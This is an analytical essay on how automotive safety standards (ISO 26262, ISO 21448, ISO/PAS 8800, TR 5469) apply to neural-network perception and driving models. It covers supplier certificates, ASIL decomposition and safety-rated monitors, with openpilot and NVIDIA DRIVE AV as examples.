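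In the example, the car is on a similar road that runs beside a motorway. The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the driver hands-off steering, which the driver accepts. The system then calculates a bad path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

The researchers analysed this first under ISO 26262, as an unintended activation of the function. They scored it S2 (severe injuries), E2 (a rare situation) and C2 (controllable by most drivers). These scores add up to 6, which gives QM. They then did a SOTIF analysis and again chose S2 and C2, but this result required the team to assess the remaining risk.

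The two analyses don't disagree about how bad the crash would be or how well drivers could avoid it. They have different rules for what to do next. Under ISO 26262, low exposure can bring a hazard down to QM. The researchers' SOTIF analysis required further work whenever both severity and controllability were above zero, however rare the situation was:

| Exposure, with S2 and C2 | ISO 26262 category | SOTIF risk assessment |
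|---|---|---|
| E2 | QM | Required |
| E3 | ASIL A | Required |
| E4 | ASIL B | Required |

The paper's text requires the assessment if either score is above zero, while its table requires it only if both are. The table's rule makes more sense, because a crash that injures nobody, or that everyone can avoid, needs no further analysis.

The QM result is also fragile. ISO 26262 suggests E2 for situations that take up less than 1% of driving time, and the researchers give no data on how often cars use roads beside motorways. If the share were a little over 1%, the exposure would be E3 and the function ASIL A. A controllability score of C3 would have the same effect, and is arguably justified because the car has just signalled that the driver can let go of the wheel.

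The researchers justified the QM rating by saying that the driver is responsible for avoiding a crash, but that does not mean the driver can avoid it. A C2 score allows for up to one driver in ten failing to avoid the crash. The researchers also acknowledge that drivers may not know which conditions the function needs.

A cause tree works backwards from the collision to its possible causes. It shows how a hidden problem in what the network learned could contribute. For instance, the training data might have included too few roads that look like motorways. A code review or unit test would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because the program would be running the network correctly.

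The researchers assumed that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit, without measuring how often any of this happens, and then showed what a team would do about it. Their first new requirement was that the system use several kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on a permitted road. They turned this into more detailed requirements. For example, the system must combine satellite positioning, cameras and radar, and it must alert the driver and slow down if confidence falls below 0.80.

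One of the example requirements allows one wrong decision about the road in ten hours of driving, or about one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. At that rate, the system would meet the example limit of one undesired event per million kilometres only if no more than about one in a thousand wrong decisions led to such an event. The researchers offer no evidence for that ratio, though they present the requirements only as a proof of concept.

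We therefore can't infer from the paper how many QM networks are dangerous, but it shows that a team can apply ISO 26262 correctly, arrive at QM and still have a hazard to deal with under ISO 21448. The standards don't contradict each other, because a QM rating under ISO 26262 never exempts a team from ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues say that people often misunderstand this, although they don't report a survey.

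They recommend a full SOTIF assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its rating. This seems right for any network whose output affects the driving. If a network only recognises the driver's face to adjust the seat while the car is parked, the team may quickly find in the first step that its errors can't injure anyone, and stop there.

### What QM means for a perception network

If a supplier describes its pedestrian-detection network as QM, a carmaker may take this to mean that ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for the network in the function the engineers analysed. The engineers may have judged the hazards rare or easy to control, or assigned the safety requirement to another component.

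The carmaker can't infer that the network rarely misses pedestrians, or that a miss would be harmless. It also can't assume the rating will apply in another vehicle, such as a robotaxi with no driver to brake.

A higher rating wouldn't show how well the network detects people, either. If the supplier developed the network to ASIL B, there should be better evidence that a software fault won't corrupt its output, but it could still miss people in dark clothing at night. To find out how often that happens, the carmaker needs test results for those conditions and an estimate of how often drivers will encounter them.

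## How trained networks fit the software standards, and what ISO/PAS 8800 changes

A supplier can get certificates for the chip, the operating system and much of the code that run a driving network without anyone assessing how the network drives. A learned controller has several layers, and different requirements apply to each:

| Layer | Example of a fault | Main source of requirements |
|---|---|---|
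| Chip | A damaged circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly | ISO 26262, hardware |
| Operating system | The network's program runs too late | ISO 26262, software |
| Inference code | A programmer's mistake makes the program read the weights in the wrong order | ISO 26262, software |
| Weights, as stored | A memory fault changes a number in the file | ISO 26262 |
| Weights, as trained | The numbers are intact but steer badly in fog | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
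| Training data | The recordings include too little fog | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Certificates are fairly common for the hardware and operating systems that neural networks run on. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *AiMotive secures ISO 26262 ASIL B certification for aiWare4 neural processing unit* reports one for a circuit design that runs neural networks. The ASIL D certificates that TÜV SÜD has given NVIDIA (2025) cover both its development process and its DriveOS operating system. But a certified chip and operating system would run a dangerous network as dependably as a safe one.

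Momenta (2026), a Chinese company that makes driving software, announced ASIL D certificates for three programs. It had obtained one for a fourth in 2024. All four are middleware, which connects the operating system to the driving software. They pass messages, start and stop programs, switch the system between states and report faults. The certificates do not cover the company's driving algorithms, including R6, an end-to-end driving model that went into production cars in 2025.

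The weights appear twice in the table because they can be wrong in two ways. Suppose training sets one weight to 0.42 and a memory fault changes it to 42. The program can detect this with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, because the checksum will no longer match. Now suppose the weight is still 0.42, but 0.37 would have made the car steer better in fog. The checksum still matches, and every layer below works correctly. UL Solutions calls errors of this second kind "misbehaviors without fault".

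### An early check of ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, made an early systematic check of how well the standard suits machine learning. They searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition for rules that apply to software components but should treat a trained model differently from a written program. They found five problem areas, all in the rules for hazard analysis and software development:

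| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may trust the automation too much, which can cause harm without a malfunction | Widen the definition of a hazard |
| Faults | Mistakes can enter through the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's layout | Require fault-finding tools made for machine learning |
| Specification | A set of examples can't describe every situation | Relax the demand for a complete specification where nobody can write one |
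| Architecture | An end-to-end network has no separate components to assess | Use machine learning only inside individual components |
| Methods | Many of the prescribed methods work only on written code | State the purpose of each method, so that engineers can find an equivalent |

ISO 21448 has since taken on part of the first problem, because it covers foreseeable misuse by drivers.

For the last problem, the researchers reviewed the 75 software methods in the standard, 34 of which concern individual units of code. Testing with extreme input values works unchanged on a network because testers don't need to know what is inside it. A walk-through, in which colleagues follow the code step by step, would need adapting. About 40% of the unit-level methods, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no meaning for a network. Many of the methods that the standard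 highly recommends carry over to networks, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

The 40% figure doesn't measure how much assurance is lost, because losing a naming rule matters much less than losing the ability to follow the program's logic.

Salay and colleagues suggested dividing the work according to what engineers can specify. Engineers can fully specify a steering limit of 3 newton-metres, so a programmer should code it. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so a network is the better tool, though engineers can still add partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. The researchers doubted that better training data alone could make a network reliable enough for the higher ASILs, so they also recommended safeguards such as a second network trained on different data.

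They advised against end-to-end driving models altogether. An assessor normally checks a complex system one component at a time, but an end-to-end model may have no stable components. Even if someone identified a group of neurons that detects lanes, the next round of training could rearrange it. Carmakers have adopted such models anyway, as R6 shows, which is evidence that the models can drive but doesn't give the assessor any components to check.

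Kirchner and colleagues propose giving the network some fixed structure, with separate branches for different sensors, so that if one branch fails, the others can continue. This might help with a broken camera. But the branches feed a shared representation of the scene, and the researchers leave the question of how to verify the branches' independence to future work.

### Why one image can cover the code

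Code coverage is a good example of a method that engineers can still apply to a network's software but that reveals very little. This function calculates one simple layer of a network:

```
def layer(inputs, weights):
    outputs = []
    for row in weights:
        total = 0
        for x, w in zip(inputs, row):
            total = total + x * w
        if total < 0:
            total = 0
        outputs.append(total)
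    return outputs
```

Each row of weights belongs to one neuron. The function multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A full network repeats similar steps through many layers.

Suppose a tester runs the network on one photograph of an empty, straight road. The program executes every line of this function. With thousands of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so the "if" decision comes out both true and false. Because that decision has only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in ISO 26262's table for ASIL D, without checking how the network responds to a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bend.

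The tester could then replace all the weights with random numbers and repeat the test. Coverage would still be 100%, although the network could no longer drive.

In ordinary control software, a branch often corresponds to a case the programmer considered, such as the driver's hands being off the wheel. In a network, the same few lines of code handle every case, and the weights determine how the response differs between cases. Instead of branches, a tester could record which neurons gave a positive total. But 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of positive and non-positive totals, and a driving network has far more neurons. Many of these combinations will never occur, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

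In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a presentation for the certification company exida, O'Brien (2025) recommends studying data coverage instead. Engineers identify the factors that affect the network's performance, such as rain or lighting, and check that the training and test data cover the full range of each.

They can then estimate how often the network will fail in a new place:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (failure rate in a condition × share of driving in that condition)

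Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 signs in clear weather and 1 in 50 in fog. In a city with fog 1% of the time, it would miss about 0.12% of signs. On a coast with fog 20% of the time, it would miss 0.48%, four times as many. These estimates are reliable only if the list of conditions includes the ones that affect the miss rate. If the misses depend on dirt on the lens, and nobody recorded that, the prediction for the coast could be badly wrong.

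### Tracing and retraining

Because engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, they also can't repair a network the way they repair ordinary code. They can correct the faulty line if the steering limiter lets through 4 newton-metres, but when a network fails to detect stop signs in the rain, they usually have to change the data or the training method, retrain, and check whether the result is better.

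Retraining also makes the effects of a change harder to trace. If a programmer changes the steering limit from 3 to 2.5 newton-metres, colleagues can work out what else the change affects, but adding 1,000 photographs of rainy roads and retraining the network may change every weight. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

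An improved average can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 test signs and the new one misses only 80, but the old version detected 50 of those 80. The team has to find out whether those 50 have something in common, such as standing just after a bend.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in the electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles, excluding mopeds. According to its scope statement, it focuses on machine learning and covers dangerous behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which are results that aren't good enough for safety even though nothing has broken.

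According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts one older standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions and extends another, ISO 21448, for output insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a network that improves an engine controller's performance but doesn't need to interpret the car's surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no hazard analysis of its own. The vehicle team still analyses hazards under the other standards and passes the resulting safety requirements to the AI team. A network therefore gets its ASIL, or its QM rating, the same way as before.

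A QM rating doesn't necessarily exempt a network from ISO/PAS 8800. If a SOTIF analysis finds a hazard that the network contributes to, Abbaspour and colleagues want the team to write safety requirements for the network and follow ISO/PAS 8800 to meet them.

The specification also requires the manufacturer to look for new risks in the field after the car goes on sale, and a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it goes back into use. This at least prevents a supplier from retraining a network and relying on the old version's approval.

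ISO concedes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, the part of the safety case where they explain why the evidence about the AI is good enough.

### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to test

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through such an argument for a network that detects road signs. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body. The example covers only the network's own insufficiencies and leaves faults in the chip and the surrounding software to ISO 26262.

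The vehicle team first decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It then works out what the detector has to do:

- detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres
- avoid reporting a stop sign in at least 99% of frames when there isn't one
- place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The detector has a 5% miss rate, but other software combines its results from many frames. A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover 80 metres, so at 30 frames a second the detector has more than 170 frames in which to find the sign. If the misses were random from frame to frame, the car would almost never overlook a sign.

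The misses may not be random, because a branch can hide a sign in every frame. A detector that always missed one sign in twenty, and found the others in every frame, could also score 95%. Hawkins starts from a limit on missed signs, but a detector could meet the requirement about frames and still exceed that limit, so the team would also have to count the signs it missed completely.

The second requirement also depends on the surrounding software. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate produces a false detection about every three seconds, so the car must not brake for a sign that appears in only one frame.

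The AI team then turns the three requirements into a training target. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it draws a box around each sign. The network must score at least 0.90 across a range of weather, lighting and sign damage. The team must also justify this number, because a network could get a high combined score while performing poorly on one of the three requirements.

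Requirements for the data follow from this target:

| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images should resemble those from the car's camera | Used a different camera with similar performance and the same resolution |
| All signs should be ones found on UK roads | Removed irrelevant signs from images collected in Germany |
| Each box should contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the people drawing the boxes and checked random samples |
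| Every type of sign should appear equally often | Merged rare wildlife signs into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Every workable combination of conditions should appear | Added artificial fog, glare and rain |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Hawkins lists six conditions, such as rain, glare and damage, with three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations. The German images contained 43 types of sign, so covering each type in each combination would take more than 74,000 images. The whole collection had about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur in practice, but the team couldn't rely on ordinary driving to supply the rest.

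People who did not work on the network then create a separate set of images to verify it. The set includes extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in poor light. In the example, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The team would still need to know what thickness of real fog that level corresponds to.

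ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to tell the vehicle team if the network meets its requirements in only some conditions. The vehicle team might then design the car to slow down in thick fog or hand control to the driver. This is clearly better than a single pass mark, because the vehicle team learns where the network is weak.

Numerical requirements may not make sense together. Abbaspour and colleagues require their road-recognition network to make no more than one wrong decision in ten hours and to be right at least 99% of the time. The network calculates a confidence score at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 times in ten hours. An error rate of 1% would allow at least 1,800 mistakes in that time, so the 99% requirement adds nothing unless the two limits count mistakes differently.

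### The missing methods for each ASIL

ISO 26262 lists the methods it highly recommends for ASIL D software, but ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent table for training an ASIL D network. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, identifies this gap, and CARIAD engineers Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke have proposed a way to fill it.

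They would add three phases to development: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. The result of each phase would need certain properties, such as robustness or the ability to handle uncertainty. Developers would test for these properties with methods graded by effectiveness, an idea taken from IEC 61508. More effective methods would support a higher ASIL.

Volkswagen teams already use the scheme, and one developer reports that it helped his team find gaps in its training data. However, CARIAD gives no figures for how the finished networks performed. The scheme would also share the software standards' lack of evidence about how much safety the higher levels add, and engineers have even less experience with networks to guide them in ranking the methods.

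ISO can reasonably defend leaving the choice open. A fixed table could soon be out of date, and O'Brien points out that open-ended requirements let companies develop better techniques. But she notes that the industry hasn't agreed how to show that the risk from AI is acceptable. Until it does, two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same network. Some version of CARIAD's table seems worth having, as long as developers treat it as a minimum and still have to meet a measured limit on errors.

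### Standards outside the car industry

The 2010 edition of the general safety standard, IEC 61508, advises against artificial intelligence at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but only for correcting faults while a system is running. The older railway software standard, EN 50128, has a similar entry. Both entries predate modern driving networks, and neither explains how to assess one.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, is more helpful. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts each use in two ways.

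The *usage level* describes what the AI does. Level A is for AI inside a safety function, and level B is for AI used in developing one. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but could still affect it, and level D is for AI that can't affect it.

The *technology class* describes how well engineers can assess the AI:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are sufficient |
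| II | Existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify methods to fill the gap |
| III | Engineers can't yet identify enough methods |

A small model with a few readable rules could be in Class I. The stop-sign detector is arguably in Class II, because its developers can state what it should find and test it across a list of conditions. An end-to-end driving model is harder to place, and someone who accepts the objections of Salay and colleagues would probably choose Class III.

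TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, it will cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. O'Brien expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to turn TR 5469's material into requirements.

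### AMLAS and learning by trial and error

The stop-sign example closely resembles an earlier method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins was lead author of its 2021 guidance. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the assurance argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

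The original method assumes that the network learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards or penalties, so the developers have no fixed dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dataset with three plans, one each for training, internal testing and independent verification. The developers can't see the verification plan while building the network.

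The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers' tests and the general verification tests gave good results. The verification team then started the vehicle close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | General verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) |
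|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements in the harder test, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The example is good evidence for having a separate team look for difficult situations, because the problem did not show up in the average over random missions.

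But the team judged the earlier results too generously. With 1,000 missions, the 60.2% success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The time limit applies to each mission, but the table reports averages, and many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even though the average was 15.9. A structured argument makes such mistakes easier to spot, but someone still has to check whether each number supports the claim based on it.

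### What suppliers' certificates cover

Several suppliers have announced that their perception software, or their AI, is certified. The details of the announcements are usually narrower than the headlines.

Helm.ai, an American company, sells camera-based perception software for Level 2+ (advanced Level 2) and Level 3 cars. In *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, the company reports that UL Solutions assessed its work. The certificate is for Level 2+ and covers "components" of the perception system that were built to assumed requirements. The components are rated ASIL B(D), which means they meet ASIL B requirements that come from splitting an ASIL D requirement. The announcement doesn't identify the components, so it is unclear whether they include any trained weights. It also doesn't give a figure for how many pedestrians or vehicles the software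 misses.

The trade press broadened the claim. In *Honda-backed Helm.ai unveils camera-vision-only AV stack*, Burnett reports that the whole product achieved ASIL B certification for both Level 2+ and Level 3. A carmaker who relied on this report could believe that an assessor had approved the software for a car whose driver is allowed to look away from the road.

The Korean supplier StradVision (2022) announced an ISO 26262 certificate from TÜV Rheinland for its management of functional safety. The certificate concerns the company's process for developing its SVNet perception software, but a page by the chipmaker Renesas, one of its partners, describes the product itself as certified to ISO 26262.

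Certificates for ISO/PAS 8800 have mostly been about process as well. Awan (2025), in *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely*, reports that Geely, a Chinese carmaker, was certified for "safety process compliance". In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland completed its first certification to the specification, which covered the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Such a certificate is evidence that the company has a sensible way to choose data, test networks and respond to problems, but not that any particular network passed its tests.

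At least one company, Synopsys, reports an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate for a product. According to Cox (2026), in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems*, the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar awarded it after an independent evaluation. Synopsys sells chip designs and engineering tools, not driving networks, so even this certificate probably covers hardware or tools that a network depends on rather than its trained weights.

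A certificate for a network's performance would have to contain more than the name of a standard. A hypothetical certificate might read: "Stop-sign detector, weights version 7, on processor X with camera Y, misses no more than one sign in 10,000 within 80 metres, in daylight and moderate rain." A carmaker could compare that limit with its own vehicle's requirements. The supplier would need new evidence for version 8, even if it came from the same training program and data.

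## Putting a quality-managed driving model behind a safety-rated monitor

Engineers have no agreed way to develop a driving network to ASIL D. Many instead let a quality-managed network propose the steering and speed, and put a small safety-rated program, the monitor, between the network and the motors to block or limit dangerous commands. They can then apply the ASIL D methods to a short program that they fully understand, such as the limiter that caps steering torque at 3 newton-metres.

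ISO 26262 permits this through decomposition, the splitting of one safety requirement between independent elements.

### The permitted splits

No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists these splits for the two highest levels:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |

The letter in brackets records the level of the original requirement. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that engineers can split a requirement at any level into one requirement at the same level and one at QM. They might do so because an element is too complex to develop at a high level, the work would cost too much, or the element's developers didn't follow ISO 26262. All three reasons could apply to a driving network.

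Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the requirement is that steering torque never exceeds 3 newton-metres, the limiter in a D(D) + QM(D) split enforces this at ASIL D, whatever torque the network requests. The network's software should also stay within this limit, but it is developed only under ordinary quality management. The split therefore frees the network from the ASIL D methods but saves no work on the limiter.

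*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes a similar case. A motor in a car is dangerous only if it starts while the car is above a certain speed, and preventing this is an ASIL D goal. QM software on the main processor decides when to run the motor. A separate chip reads the car's speed and disables the motor's drive circuit above the threshold. The chip has its own clock and power supply, needs no operating system and costs about a tenth as much as a processor. The B(D) + B(D) alternative would need two full processors running deliberately different software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive.

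Decomposition lets engineers apply less rigour in guarding against systematic mistakes, such as bugs. It doesn't relax the limits on random hardware failures, so the hardware in this example still has to meet the ASIL D targets. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped draft the standard, warns that companies have sometimes applied the method in ways that conflict with its intent.

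### Independence

Adding a monitor lowers the network's required ASIL only if the engineers show that the two elements are sufficiently independent. If they can't, both elements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The network would then need to meet ASIL D.

Freedom from interference lets QM and safety-rated programs share a computer, but independence requires more. A single event can disable two elements even if no fault spreads from one to the other. For example, a dip in the power supply might reset both the network's computer and the limiter.

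Part 9 of ISO 26262 therefore includes a dependent-failure analysis. Engineers list everything the elements share and work out how each shared item could defeat both. For a network and a limiter on one chip, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The network's program overwrites the stored limit | Hardware that blocks writes to the limiter's memory |
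| Power supply | Both programs stop while the motor holds its last command | A motor that releases the wheel when commands stop |
| Speed sensor | A false low speed makes the network steer too hard and the limiter allow it | A second source of speed data |
| Specification | Both teams work from the same wrong limit | A separate check of the limit on a test track |

Favaro and Piovesan first considered putting the motor software and its safety check on one processor. They dropped this design because the two would share an operating system, memory and arithmetic circuits, and proving independence would have taken too much work.

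### The Simplex design

The idea of guarding a complex controller with a simple one is older than ISO 26262. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers can check thoroughly stands by. Decision logic switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to put the machine in an unsafe state.

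The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the network isn't braking. The simple controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 25 metres. If the controller takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres before braking, so the decision logic must switch at least 29 metres from the lorry. If it waits until 15 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 54 km/h even if the simple controller works perfectly.

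Simplex describes how to arrange the controllers, and decomposition determines how rigorously engineers must develop them. In principle, the complex controller could be QM if the simple controller and decision logic were independent of it and satisfied the safety requirement by themselves. But the decision logic in this example needs the distance to the lorry. A torque limiter doesn't, which makes it much easier to build and check.

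### How openpilot limits its network

openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, uses a limiter of this kind. Its developer, comma.ai, sells a device that connects to a car's wiring and replaces the built-in lane-keeping and cruise-control functions. A neural network on the device plans a path from camera images, and other software turns the path into steering, accelerator and brake commands. Before these reach the car, they pass through separate firmware, written in C, on a small board called panda.

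When panda starts up, it sends nothing to the car. Once it is in the right mode for that model of car, a variable called `controls_allowed` determines whether commands can pass. Turning on cruise control sets it to true, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to false. Panda also limits how strongly the commands it lets through can act on the car.

comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The car also must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For steering, comma.ai takes its limits from two ISO standards for driver assistance and translates them into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for 1 metre of sideways movement.

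That leaves the driver little time. If the sideways acceleration is constant, moving 1 metre in 0.9 seconds takes about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the driver starts to correct the steering after 0.7 seconds, roughly the response time one study found after a lane-departure warning, the car has already moved 0.6 metres. If the driver then steers back equally hard, the car moves another 0.6 metres before the drift stops, for a total of 1.2 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side, so even an attentive driver could briefly cross the line.

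comma.ai checks the firmware much more strictly than anyone could check the network's weights. The documentation for *opendbc*, its repository for the firmware and car interfaces, lists static analysis, a check against the MISRA C:2012 coding rules, strict compiler settings and unit tests for each supported type of car. The tests must run every line of the safety code. comma.ai also uses a mutation test, which means planting faults on purpose to see whether the checks catch them. The one it lists tests the MISRA checker, so it doesn't show whether the unit tests would catch a mistake in the steering limit.

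Full line coverage is also weaker than the branch coverage and MC/DC that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D. comma.ai says it observes ISO 26262 guidelines, but this is its own description, not a certificate. The company doesn't claim an ASIL for the firmware.

### Whether openpilot's safety depends on the network

comma.ai says in the undated blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". The company tells users they can freely modify the model as long as they leave panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

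The statement is right about the limits panda enforces. If someone replaced the network's weights with random numbers, the car would drive terribly, but panda would still cap the steering, and pressing the brake pedal would still end automated control. The car's own steering computer may add limits, because openpilot uses the messages the manufacturer designed for driver assistance.

comma.ai relies on the driver to keep the car on the road. The company argues in its post that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system, but this is true only if the driver is ready to steer. If the steering request drops to zero on a bend with a radius of 500 metres and the car goes straight at 100 km/h, it will be 1 metre off its path in about 1.1 seconds. That is almost as fast as it would drift under the worst steering error that panda permits.

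openpilot has a camera-based monitor to keep the driver attentive. The post doesn't explain how it recognises distraction, but systems that judge a driver's gaze from video usually use a trained network. If openpilot's does too, then its safety depends on a neural network, though not on the one that steers. comma.ai itself treats the driver monitor as essential. It bans modified versions of openpilot from its servers if they disable or weaken it, and says that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

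A carmaker using the same design would also have to check that the network is QM. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), an account of how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, describes such a design, in which an ASIL D limiter prevents extreme steering and the driver corrects gentler errors. Because these gentler errors are easy to control (C1), Werling and colleagues expect them to be QM in most cases. The carmaker would then use ISO 21448 to set a performance target, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and test against it on the road.

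But C1 doesn't always lead to QM. On fast divided highways, NHTSA's lane-centring study rated too little steering as ASIL B even with an attentive driver. To keep the network QM on such roads, the carmaker would have to justify C0 or find another element to meet the ASIL B requirement. A torque limiter can't meet it because it can't add steering that the network failed to request.

### NVIDIA's parallel driving software

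NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has a more capable backup because it contains two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, while a "classical" stack runs in parallel and provides redundancy and safety limits. At the announcement, NVIDIA expected the Level 2 system to reach US roads by the end of 2026.

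NVIDIA's product page describes the classical part as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" but doesn't name the certifier, the standard or the scope. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another NVIDIA page, mentions development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, which is a different claim from saying that the stack itself is certified.

NVIDIA has described the transfer of control in two ways. TechInformed quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car chooses the safest and most comfortable path, which Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said was usually the AI's. Both descriptions could be true if the evaluator uses both confidence and a comparison of the paths.

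| | openpilot | NVIDIA DRIVE AV |
|---|---|---|
| What normally plans the driving | Neural network | End-to-end AI stack |
| What guards it | Firmware that blocks or limits commands | A second stack with its own perception and planning |
| After an intervention | The driver has to steer or brake as needed | The car can follow the classical stack's path |
| Company's safety claim | Observes ISO 26262 guidelines | The classical stack is "safety-certified" |

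The two-stack design makes sense because an end-to-end model is hard to check in parts. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research, said in the company's announcement of its Halos safety system that such models "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* quotes Huang as saying of NVIDIA's driving model, "we don't know what it can't do".

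Safety depends on the evaluator's choice, because the classical stack's certificate doesn't help if the evaluator picks a bad AI path over a good classical one. An AI stack can assign high confidence to a wrong path, so the evaluator needs some evidence besides that confidence. If the evaluator weighs both safety and comfort, the design must ensure that comfort never outweighs a serious danger.

RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks run on one Orin chip. They could still be independent, because hardware can keep programs apart on a shared chip. But the dependent-failure analysis would have to cover the chip, its power supply and any shared sensors. At Level 2, the driver can still take over if everything stops.

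### When the dangerous error is a failure to act

A limiter can prevent a car from braking or steering too hard, but it can't make the car brake for a pedestrian. If the network fails to detect someone and doesn't request braking, its output is within every limit, so the limiter passes it on. To catch this error, a monitor needs information about the surroundings.

One lightweight approach is to monitor the network's output for suspicious patterns. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested this on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector was required to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it broke this requirement 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the detector lost a pedestrian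 for 12 frames in glare, and the monitor reacted because a tracked person had suddenly vanished.

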